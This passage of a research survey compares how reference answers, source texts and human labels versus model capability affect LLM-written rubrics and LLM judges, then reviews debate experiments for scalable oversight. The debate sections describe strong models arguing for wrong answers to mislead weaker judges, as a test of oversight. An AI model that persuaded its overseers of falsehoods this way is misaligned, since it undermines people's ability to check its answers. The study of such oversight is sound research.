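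*Rubricon*, from October 2026, comes closest to repeating the experiment with references. It includes QSRG, a 30-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to write rubrics. QSRG wrote one set of rubrics from the question alone and another with extra context (example responses by other models and any expert material the benchmark offered). GPT-5.1 received the same kinds of context. The table gives the rank correlation with expert rubrics on the two largest benchmarks, HealthBench and PRBench. PRBench is a set of finance and law tasks, and its expert material is step-by-step reasoning.

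| Author | Context | HealthBench | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| QSRG | Question only | 0.172 | 0.226 |
| QSRG | With examples and expert material | 0.279 | 0.353 |
| GPT-5.1, selected draft | With examples and expert material | 0.339 | 0.421 |

The context added 0.107 and 0.127, and switching from QSRG to GPT-5.1 added another 0.060 and 0.068. These gains are several times larger than the standard errors of about 0.01, but they don't cleanly separate privileged information from superior capability. Some of the example responses in the context came from GPT-5.1, so the context also gave QSRG a stronger model's work. On ACE, a set of consumer questions without expert material, the example responses alone added 0.076. The switch to GPT-5.1 also changed more than the model, because the GPT-5.1 draft was chosen from five and used a different prompt.

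*Rubrics as Rewards* has no rubrics written with references by its stronger author, GPT-4o, and *Rubricon* has none written from the question alone by its stronger author, GPT-5.1. Without these conditions, neither experiment can show whether a stronger author needs the extra information less.

*Rubricon* also found a drawback to using references. In one variant, a model compared responses with an expert's answer and turned the differences into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's incidental choices, which would penalise other correct answers. The "about 150 mEq" criterion in the sodium bicarbonate example has the same weakness.

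### People who saw only the instruction

In RubricBench, the rubric authors with the advantage were people, and they worked without a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 instructions, each with two responses and a label for the one that people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric from each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged the two, keeping only criteria with consensus. A model then had to pick the preferred response under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric.

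| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so two of these judges did worse than chance on their own, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead models. They kept pairs in which the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, as well as pairs on which judge models made several reasoning errors. Human rubrics may therefore not improve accuracy on ordinary pairs by as much as the roughly 27 points seen here. The annotators were also not completely isolated from responses, since quality control included trying out rubrics on responses from other models.

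Even so, the gap is several times larger than any difference between rubric authors in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One possible explanation is that people are more capable of working out what a good response to an instruction requires. The other is that the annotators have information the models lack about how people like them judge responses.

The gap has hardly shrunk as models have improved, which is evidence against capability as the cause. It is slightly larger for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini-3-Pro has the highest accuracy with its own rubrics, but mainly because it is a better judge without them. Its rubrics add 3.1 points to its accuracy, compared with 6.5 for GPT-4o-mini. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-5.4 in *Support Vector Rubrics*, and it scored 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with its own. GPT-4o-mini, a far weaker model, reaches 73.4% with human-written rubrics.

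Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap with human rubrics either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each instruction from 4 to 32, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per instruction, but only 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself.

The content of the human rubrics also makes a lack of skill an unlikely explanation. One instruction implies that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, which any current model can work out. The models seem to misjudge which of many reasonable criteria should be decisive. The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered 54% of the human criteria, and it started from general criteria that people had selected. Across the five methods, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing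 in the human rubrics.

The gap between human and model-written rubrics was widest on safety. Most judges picked the preferred response in 25% to 39% of safety pairs when they used model-written rubrics, and in about 90% when they used human ones. Whether an assistant should refuse a borderline request depends partly on policy, so a model can understand the request perfectly and still not know which response the annotators wanted.

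### Giving the author labelled examples

If the models lack knowledge of human standards, then supplying that knowledge should help an author whose capability stays the same. Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as both author and judge. Their method starts from 36,591 pairs of responses with labels for the preferred one, taken from a dataset called HelpSteer3. The steps are:

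1. The author looks at a labelled pair and proposes criteria that tell the preferred response from the rejected one. The criteria from all pairs go into a shared bank, without duplicates.
2. A small network learns which criteria apply to which kind of prompt, and each criterion gets a weight according to how well it predicts the labels.
3. The author writes new inferior responses that the current criteria barely distinguish from the preferred ones, and proposes further criteria for these hard cases. Criteria that contribute little drop out, and the cycle repeats for three rounds.

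For a new prompt, the network picks six criteria from the bank without looking at the responses. On RubricBench, these criteria raised accuracy from 59.0% with the model's own rubrics to 82.8%, close to the 83.1% it reached with human rubrics. The bank also worked for four other judges without retraining, and GPT-4o-mini scored 80.3% with it.

This is an information gain of 23.8 points with the author held fixed. Sun and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of the method at a time. When the six selected criteria all counted equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only 5.3 points above the model's own rubrics. When the author described good responses in general instead of contrasting the two in a pair, accuracy was still 73.5%. GPT-OSS-120B could evidently write useful criteria already, and most of the gain came from learning from the labels how much each criterion matters to people.

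But the method did not reconstruct the annotators' reasoning. Both kinds of rubric led to the right verdict on 798 of the 1,147 pairs, only the learned bank did on 152, only the human rubrics on 155, and neither on 42. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 0.828 × 0.831 = 69% of pairs, or about 789, close to the actual 798. Rubrics that expressed the same standards should fail on the same pairs more often than that. In one case, the verdict from the learned criteria favored a list of suggestions for improving a student's self-introduction over the revised text the student had asked for.

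Another reason for caution is that HelpSteer3 is also one of the datasets from which RubricBench took its pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of thirteen words with their test sets, but any habits of the people who labelled HelpSteer3 would remain in both the training and test data. On three more general benchmarks, the learned bank barely improved on GPT-OSS-120B judging without a rubric (87.2% against 87.0%), although the model's own rubrics lowered its accuracy to 78.5%.

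Labels alone also do not guarantee success. With rubrics from Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter author that other researchers trained on human preferences, the same GPT-OSS-120B judge scored just 52.0% on RubricBench. OpenRubrics, which also learned from preference data, reached 57.5% in *Rubricon*'s test, which counted only pairs with clearly different scores. Either these systems learned less from their labels, or the method of Sun and colleagues succeeded partly because of the overlap in sources.

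Dhole gave the rubric author finished rubrics instead of labelled pairs. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations, either from the conversation alone, after seeing physicians' rubrics for 20 other conversations chosen at random, or after seeing physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar conversations. Dhole then measured how well the human-written responses' scores under the model's rubrics correlated with their scores under the physicians' rubrics.

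| What Qwen3-14B saw | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.426 |
| Plus 20 random rubrics | 0.466 |
| Plus 20 rubrics for similar conversations | 0.495 |
| The same, with the model's reasoning step off | 0.545 |

The last row is not comparable with the first two because the model reasoned before writing in those two but not in the last. With reasoning on in every condition, examples of any kind added 0.040, and choosing similar ones added another 0.029.

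Part of this gain came from learning how HealthBench's negative points work, rather than what physicians look for. One conversation came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. Without examples, Qwen3-14B wrote a criterion that took 5 points away from a response that "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", which a good response should do. Five of its ten criteria gave a negative weight to something desirable. After it had seen rubrics for similar conversations, only one criterion in twelve did.

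A more capable author may not need such lessons. *Rubricon* reports that adding expert rubrics from other tasks to its prompt, which already contained detailed guidance, brought no improvement with GPT-5.1. It gives no figures, but the result is consistent with the idea that capability can substitute for examples when the examples mainly explain the format.

### Training an author without human labels

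GenRubric is evidence for the capability reading because it improves a rubric author without giving it new human judgements. The author is first trained on about 207,000 synthetic and previously published rubrics, and then writes eight rubrics for the same question. A fixed model writes one response to suit each rubric and grades every response against all eight. A rubric earns a high reward if the response written for it also does well on the other seven. A rubric with gaps should lead to a response with gaps, which should then score lower on the other rubrics. The author also earns smaller rewards for criteria that separate the responses and do not repeat each other.

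With an 8-billion-parameter author, the correlation with expert rubrics on the 700 questions was 0.17 before any training, 0.32 after the initial training and 0.45 after the reinforcement learning, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.43. Reinforcement learning alone raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.28. The reinforcement learning questions came partly from HealthBench and PRBench, but Chen and colleagues excluded the test questions and discarded all answers, rubrics and labels. The author therefore became better at predicting expert rankings without seeing any more of the experts' judgements, though it may have learned some skill or taste from the fixed model that wrote and graded the responses.

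GenRubric's lead over GPT-5.2 is less impressive than it looks, because its rubrics are about twice as long and length helps by itself. When *Rubricon* pooled the criteria of five GPT-5.1 drafts, the average correlation across four benchmarks rose from 0.364 to 0.402. That increase is larger than GenRubric's lead over GPT-5.2, but much smaller than GenRubric's improvement through training.

Pooling drafts helped here, but writing more rubrics did not help judges on RubricBench, probably because the two tests require different things. The eight responses in GenRubric's test come from models ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, so a rubric that covers the subject thoroughly will put most of them in the right order. In RubricBench, the worse response is often longer and more polished, so a thorough rubric can reward the wrong one, and the rubric author has to know what people consider decisive.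 When Chen and colleagues kept only the three responses that experts had rated highest, the correlation fell to 0.21 for their 8-billion-parameter rubric author and 0.17 for GPT-5.2. Correlations usually drop when the candidates are more alike, but the result is consistent with covering the subject being easier than knowing what people consider decisive.

Both readings therefore seem right about different parts of a rubric. A more capable or better-trained author can work out more of what a response should contain, but has a harder time learning from the question alone how people would weigh those things against each other. Nobody has tested this directly with these systems. Chen and colleagues did not run GenRubric on RubricBench, where this explanation predicts a much smaller improvement.

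### Human standards as privileged information

These results support counting knowledge of human standards as privileged information. When a user asked about savings over 30 years without giving an interest rate, RubricBench's annotators wanted the response to ask for the rate. Another group, such as teachers preparing a lesson on compound interest, might prefer an example that assumes a 3% rate. A rubric author cannot tell from the question which group will do the grading, so two authors equally skilled at math can write opposite rubrics, and the one who knows the graders has the advantage. The data-processing inequality applies to such preferences as it does to missing facts.

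This knowledge concerns a standard that applies to thousands of tasks, whereas a reference answer, or a paper from which a system extracts criteria, helps with only one or a few. The rubric author in *Support Vector Rubrics*, for example, had no labels for the RubricBench pairs and learned what it needed from other prompts. Developers can also train this knowledge into a model, so GPT-4o's lead in *Rubrics as Rewards* over the other rubric authors that saw no reference answer could come from more training on what people like to read as well as from better medical reasoning.

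One can object that the models already have this knowledge. They have read vast amounts of human writing, and a model that ignored the missing interest rate could probably explain, if asked, why a careful adviser would want to know it. In that case, the models are failing to use what they know, and a better prompt should fix the problem. Attempts so far have not fixed it. In *Rubricon*, GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics with detailed guidance, example responses and two rounds of refinement, but the rubrics still agreed with people on only 59.8% of the RubricBench pairs that they clearly separated. This is evidence against the objection but doesn't refute it, since a different prompt or a stronger model might do better.

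The distinction matters for tasks without a known answer. People who cannot solve a problem may still know to include rubric criteria that a response should state its assumptions and what it could not establish. They cannot usefully add "states the correct dose" without knowing the dose. A reference answer written by the rubric author itself adds no outside information about the dose.

It also affects how to read the 3.5 points from reference answers in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A clinician's answer conveys both facts about one case and habits that apply to all cases. An experimenter could separate the two by showing the author clinicians' answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the habits but not the facts. Dhole's random examples come close to this, but they were rubrics, not answers. With its reasoning on, Qwen3-14B gained 0.069 from seeing physicians' rubrics, and the random examples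 account for 0.040 of that, or more than half.

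## Experiments that vary what the judge is shown

Experiments on judges are simpler than those on rubric authors. A researcher gives the same model the same response and instructions, adds or removes one text, and compares the verdicts with human labels. Apart from chance, only that text can explain a change in the verdicts. Using a stronger judge with the same input measures the effect of capability just as directly. These studies can therefore test all four combinations (a weaker or stronger judge, with or without the text), which the studies of rubric authors did not.

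### Judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues compared three commercial models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini. One test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages. Human annotators had marked the errors in each answer. The judges read 300 answers, 250 of which contained errors, both with and without the passages, and quoted any text they judged to be wrong.

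The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the quoted text that the annotators had marked, and recall, the share of the marked text that the judge quoted.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a judge cannot score well by flagging everything. Without the passages, Opus found about 75% of the marked text, but its F1 of 0.217 implies that only about 13% of the text it quoted was marked.

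| Judge | F1 without passages | F1 with passages | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 | 0.143 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 | 0.194 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 | 0.259 |

The most capable judge did worse without the passages than Gemini, a mid-tier model, did with them. Replacing Gemini with Opus added 0.024 when the judge had no passages to check the answer against and 0.140 when it did, an interaction of +0.116. Information and capability were complements here, which is possible in theory when the answer depends on facts outside the question.

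In a second test, the three judges had to decide whether a document supported a given claim, using 1,100 claims from the benchmark LLM-AggreFact. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Flagging every claim scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Gemini rose from 0.575 to 0.795, and neither Claude model beat it when all three had the document. The interaction on this test was therefore close to zero.

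Extra text of any kind might make a judge more careful, so Kumar and colleagues also tried giving Gemini the passages for a different question. It then found more of the errors (76% instead of 61%), but it also raised 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, up from 12.4. With the right passages it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false complaints. (These figures use a looser scoring method, in which a small model decides whether a complaint refers to a marked error.)

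The comparison covers a narrow range of judges. Two of the three belong to the same tier, and Kumar and colleagues dropped a fourth because of its cost. They describe the judges' similar scores when not shown the source as a plateau over this range, and do not rule out that another judge could do better. A model with more knowledge from training might recognise more of the errors.

The choice of tasks also favours information over capability. In most of these datasets, a judge can only detect an error by comparing the response with its source. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence lies. Showing the judge the source raised recall by 0.21 on average when the evidence was entirely outside the response, and lowered it by 0.10 when the evidence was entirely inside. They would probably have found a larger effect of capability and a smaller effect of information on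 closed maths problems.

Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues turned their predictions into 83 conditions with numerical thresholds. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Every condition that used an information-theoretic quantity to predict which individual items would benefit from the source failed. The predictions were stored in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so nobody else can confirm that they were written before the experiments.

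### When a correct reference misleads

Many evaluators have a reference answer but no source document to give the judge. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on FRANK, a set of machine-written news summaries with a label for whether each sentence is factually correct. The reference for each article was a summary written by a person. Gemini judged 310 summaries under four conditions.

| Shown with the summary | Incorrect sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
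|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The article helped by stopping the judge from rejecting correct sentences. Adding the reference removed about three quarters of that improvement in balanced accuracy and 82% of the improvement in precision. The reference was correct, but it may have misled the judge by leaving out details. Suppose an article about a flood reports three deaths and a closed bridge, and the reference mentions only the deaths. A summary that mentions the bridge is accurate, but the judge may treat the bridge as an invention because it isn't in the reference.

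It is less clear why the judge made this mistake even when it was shown the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts takes less effort than searching an article, but they did not test this. Two further runs gave almost the same scores, though every run used the same judge and summaries.

The reference had the opposite effect on questions with a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, a test of factual errors, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the response, 0.852 when it also saw a text containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the text. Part of the reference's lead over the text arises because correct responses repeat the reference, which makes them easy to accept. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it was 85% with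 the text and 88% with the reference.

*From Text to Voice* (2026) studies models that operate other software by issuing commands. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, gave higher scores when they could not see the correct command. As may have happened in FRANK, the judges who saw the reference may have penalised harmless deviations, but those without it may instead have missed real errors.

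*RAVEL* (2026) found that references can be very useful for judging open-ended writing. Its judge scored pairs of texts that people had also rated. Removing the reference reduced agreement with people more than removing the rubric did, and left the judge at 56% on the end-to-end writing task, barely better than guessing. The result may differ from FRANK's because the judges had different tasks. A judge checking facts can mistake an accurate detail for an error if the reference omits it, but a good example can still help a judge decide which of two texts is better.

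A rubric author that turns a reference into requirements, as one did in *Rubricon*, can cause the same harm as the reference did on FRANK. The author can reduce the problem by requiring "reports the flood's main consequences" instead of listing the specific consequences in the reference, but it has to judge for itself which details are optional.

### Judges that could not answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses finance questions with definite answers to test judges. One is about how a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000 affects the accounts for the first nine months. The expense for a full year is half of the $21,000 total, so the expense for nine months is 9/12 of that, or $7,875. Financial professionals wrote 160 such questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The study added 40 maths and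 reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench, after correcting 15 of the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for them.

Six models answered all the questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. For every question, Krumdick and colleagues therefore knew whether the judge could answer it. In the main test, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. They measured its agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

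κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | κ without reference | κ with human reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
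| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The reference helped both judges three to four times as much on questions they had got wrong as on questions they had got right. In this sense it substituted for capability, as one would expect when the question alone determines the answer. With the reference, GPT-4o graded the questions it had got wrong almost as well as the others, so most of its difficulty must have come from not knowing the answer, rather than from those questions being harder to grade.

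The small Qwen model agreed with the experts more when it had human references than GPT-4o did without references. Results for different judges are not strictly comparable, because each judge missed different questions, but the advantage is clear when the judges graded one response at a time. Qwen with references reached a κ of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it could not, while GPT-4o without references reached 0.46 and 0.16. When both had references, GPT-4o remained ahead of Qwen, so capability still mattered. A judge has to understand a long response well enough to see whether it matches the reference.

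Who wrote the reference mattered less than whether it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a κ of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with a human-written one, though the margins of error on the last two overlap. With a human-written reference deliberately edited to be wrong, κ fell to 0.21.

GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly, and experts had to identify which answers were correct. A verified reference from a model therefore depends on human knowledge as well as the model's work. An unverified reference can make grading worse. When GPT-4o used its own answers to grade questions it had got wrong, its κ dropped from 0.30 to 0.16.

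### References from a stronger model

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote references for 11 weaker judges. GPT-4o saw only the instructions, which the judges also saw, so its references gave them information that came from its greater capability.

If a stronger model wrote the reference, removing it only takes away that model's help. A resulting drop in the judge's accuracy therefore reflects the stronger model's capability, even though it looks like the effect of privileged information. On tasks that nobody has solved, a stronger model can still write a reference for a weaker judge, but when the judge is the strongest model available, no stronger model can write one for it.

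The judges chose the better of two responses, and their choices were scored against human labels. Across 1,385 pairs from five datasets, average accuracy was 73.7% without references and 79.1% with references written by GPT-4o. Weak judges generally gained the most. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

This 5.4-point gain does not measure the value of GPT-4o's capability, because the prompt changed too. The prompt with references told the judge in detail how to use them, for example to check facts against the reference and to discount material that went beyond it. An older prompt allows a cleaner comparison:

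| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Older | None | 72.3% |
| Older | The judge's own | 73.3% |
| Older | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| New, without reference | None | 73.7% |
| New, with reference | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

With the older prompt, replacing a judge's own reference with GPT-4o's raised the average score by 0.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval on each average is about ±1.3 points. The two judges with about 70 billion parameters did no better with GPT-4o's references than with their own (82.6% against 82.9%), while judges with up to 9 billion parameters did slightly better (69.4% against 68.5%). Judges given the same GPT-4o references scored 5.1 points higher with the new prompt, which explained how to use them.

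Shi and colleagues report no run in which the 11 judges used their own references with the new prompt, so we cannot tell how much of the larger gain required a stronger model. They did test references from weaker models with two of the judges, on four of the datasets. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.0% without references, 73.1% with references from the small model Tulu-2-7B and 73.5% with GPT-4o's, so most of its gain did not depend on a strong author. Llama-3.1-70B barely benefited from Tulu's references (83.2% to 83.4%) but reached 85.6% with GPT-4o's. A weak judge seems to benefit from having almost any concrete answer to compare with, much as a weak policy in *Rubrics as Rewards* benefited from rubrics by Qwen-7B.

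References also raised the judges' accuracy on a set of summaries, from 71.0% to 74.5%. This fits the explanation for the conflict between FRANK and *RAVEL*, since these judges chose between two summaries rather than deciding whether each sentence was true.

On LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse response often looks more appealing, GPT-4o scored 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with references it wrote itself, and 88.4% after a human expert edited some of those references. GPT-4.1's scores followed the same pattern (85.3%, 86.7% and 88.6%). The expert did not see the responses or the labels, so the edits could not be tailored to them.

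This is still weak evidence that human references help strong judges. The expert edited only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, so its score on those pairs had more room to rise than to fall. The 1.6-point improvement amounts to about five pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o scores 88.9% on the same dataset with its own unedited references, higher than its score with the expert's edits.

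Shi and colleagues also used references in training. They first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to about 60,000 instructions. The model then wrote five new responses to each instruction, compared them itself, and learned to prefer the better ones. It scored 73.1% on the benchmark AlpacaEval when trained with DeepSeek's answers shown during these comparisons, and 67.5% when trained without them. The judge and the policy were the same model, so the 5.6-point gain came from DeepSeek's text. In a separate run of the whole procedure, references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

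### From judges to rubric authors

A missing source or an incorrect reference limits rubric authors as it limits judges, but how much a source helps a judge is a less reliable guide to how much it helps an author. A judge can check each claim in the response against the source, whereas a rubric author usually writes before any response exists. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a judge shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim in the response, or 11% of the source, still caught 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had the full source. This suggests that a short rubric could in principle pass on most of what matters in a long document, but those sentences were selected using the response's claims, which a rubric author has to guess.

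Another experiment by Kumar and colleagues is closer to the use of a rubric. On 166 answers from RAGTruth, they varied whether the judge saw the retrieved passages and whether it saw a list of what counts as an error. The passages raised the share of errors found by about 32 percentage points. The list did not help the judge find more errors, but it removed about 3.6 false complaints per error-free answer. A general reference-free rubric may likewise keep the judge from objecting to acceptable responses without telling it any facts. They made this split after seeing the data, and their original prediction, which also covered a different kind of judge, had failed.

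Judges also do not always use the information they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided, so a response that matched the new reference should have passed. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because judges rejected responses that matched it. When the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed, accuracy hardly changed.

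Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference, but reasoning before the verdict seems to help. On the altered science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% and the reasoning version scored 85.2%. GPT-5 scored 95.3%, only 2.3 points below its score with the correct references.

Lee and colleagues tested reference answers rather than rubrics, and a judge may more easily check whether a response "states 150 minutes" than mark 150 correct when its own answer is 120. Ignoring a reference can also be the right decision. Krumdick and colleagues observed judges overruling a wrong reference and grading the response correctly. But ignoring the reference is a mistake when the author is right and the judge is wrong, which is when a better-informed or more capable author has the most to offer.

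## Debate experiments with hidden texts and with weaker judges

Debate researchers faced the same confound before rubrics became common. In a debate, two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge finds the truth even on questions it could not answer alone. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst case of training on human feedback, where the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A stricter comparison is direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the options. Debate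 can beat consultancy merely because consultants defending wrong answers mislead judges, but if it beats direct answering, the debaters have helped the judge.

### A story that only the debaters can read

Debate experiments need questions that the researchers can answer but the judge cannot. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the common solution. The debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, which the judge does not read, and argue over two possible answers to a question about it. They can quote the story, and the judge knows that certified quotations are genuine. The stories and questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset.

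*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested this with people in every role, including half of New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With AI debaters and consultants the figures were 78% and 80%, at least partly because the AI was much worse at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported a clear gain with model debaters:

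| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Both kinds of judge scored 28 points higher with debate than when answering directly. Even a skilled judge can't work out what happens in a story it hasn't read, so most of the gain comes from information the debaters give the judge.

The arguments may have contributed little. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's case. Accuracy was close to the 77% that judges reached with debate, so either the debaters were not really refuting each other or the judge did not benefit from the refutations. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the 2024 QuALITY results also suggest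 that judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds of debate did not help. Debating skill did have some effect, since training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points.

### The same method without a hidden text

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and his co-authors at Google DeepMind doubt that hiding a story from the judge is a good model of the problem. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in many capabilities, including mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Experiments should therefore create these gaps too, not just withhold a text.

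"On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs" reports debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, only the debaters could read an article. Five had no hidden text and covered school maths, formal logic, common misconceptions, general knowledge and very difficult science. The ninth combined text with images. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The table compares debate with the judge answering directly, also without seeing the article.

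| Judge | Debate, with hidden article | Debate, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate helped every judge except the weakest on tasks with a hidden article, but it clearly helped only GPT-3.5 on tasks without one. On the latter tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap, and Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments. The capability gap was a suitable size for the other two judges, but debate helped them only a little or not at all. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

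Even on the tasks with an article, every judge, including Gemma, did best when it could read the article and answer directly instead of relying on a debate. In a further experiment with several models as debaters, stronger debaters also improved the judge's accuracy on these tasks. On tasks without a hidden text, the debaters differed less and had less effect on the judge.

The transcripts suggest that a capability gap is harder to bridge because a judge can fail to use a correct argument even when a debater presents it. The team read twelve debates on logic problems in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. The judge's own logical errors caused eleven of the failures, although the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

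Debate beat consultancy on the tasks without a hidden text, but a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half of the time is easy to beat. In a more realistic test, the consultant defended the answer it preferred, which was correct for 84% of these questions. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges noticed the wrong choices much more often but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. An opponent can therefore be valuable without a hidden text, even if the judge's overall accuracy hardly changes.

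Creating a skill gap with human judges was also difficult. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment in which people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce. The team abandoned the design after two pilots, mainly because they could not get models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

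### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues tried again in October 2026 with much stronger models. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

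To create a capability gap without a hidden text, Carro and colleagues chose as judges both models that score lower than Opus 4.5 on public benchmarks and people without expertise in the subject. They recruited 507 people across five conditions and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
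| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy brought no improvement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant.

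The 16-point gain in human accuracy is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. Without debate, people scored 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so debates that only confused people into choosing at random would have raised accuracy by 8.7 points. With about a hundred people in each condition, the 57.6% accuracy with debate is also not clearly better than chance.

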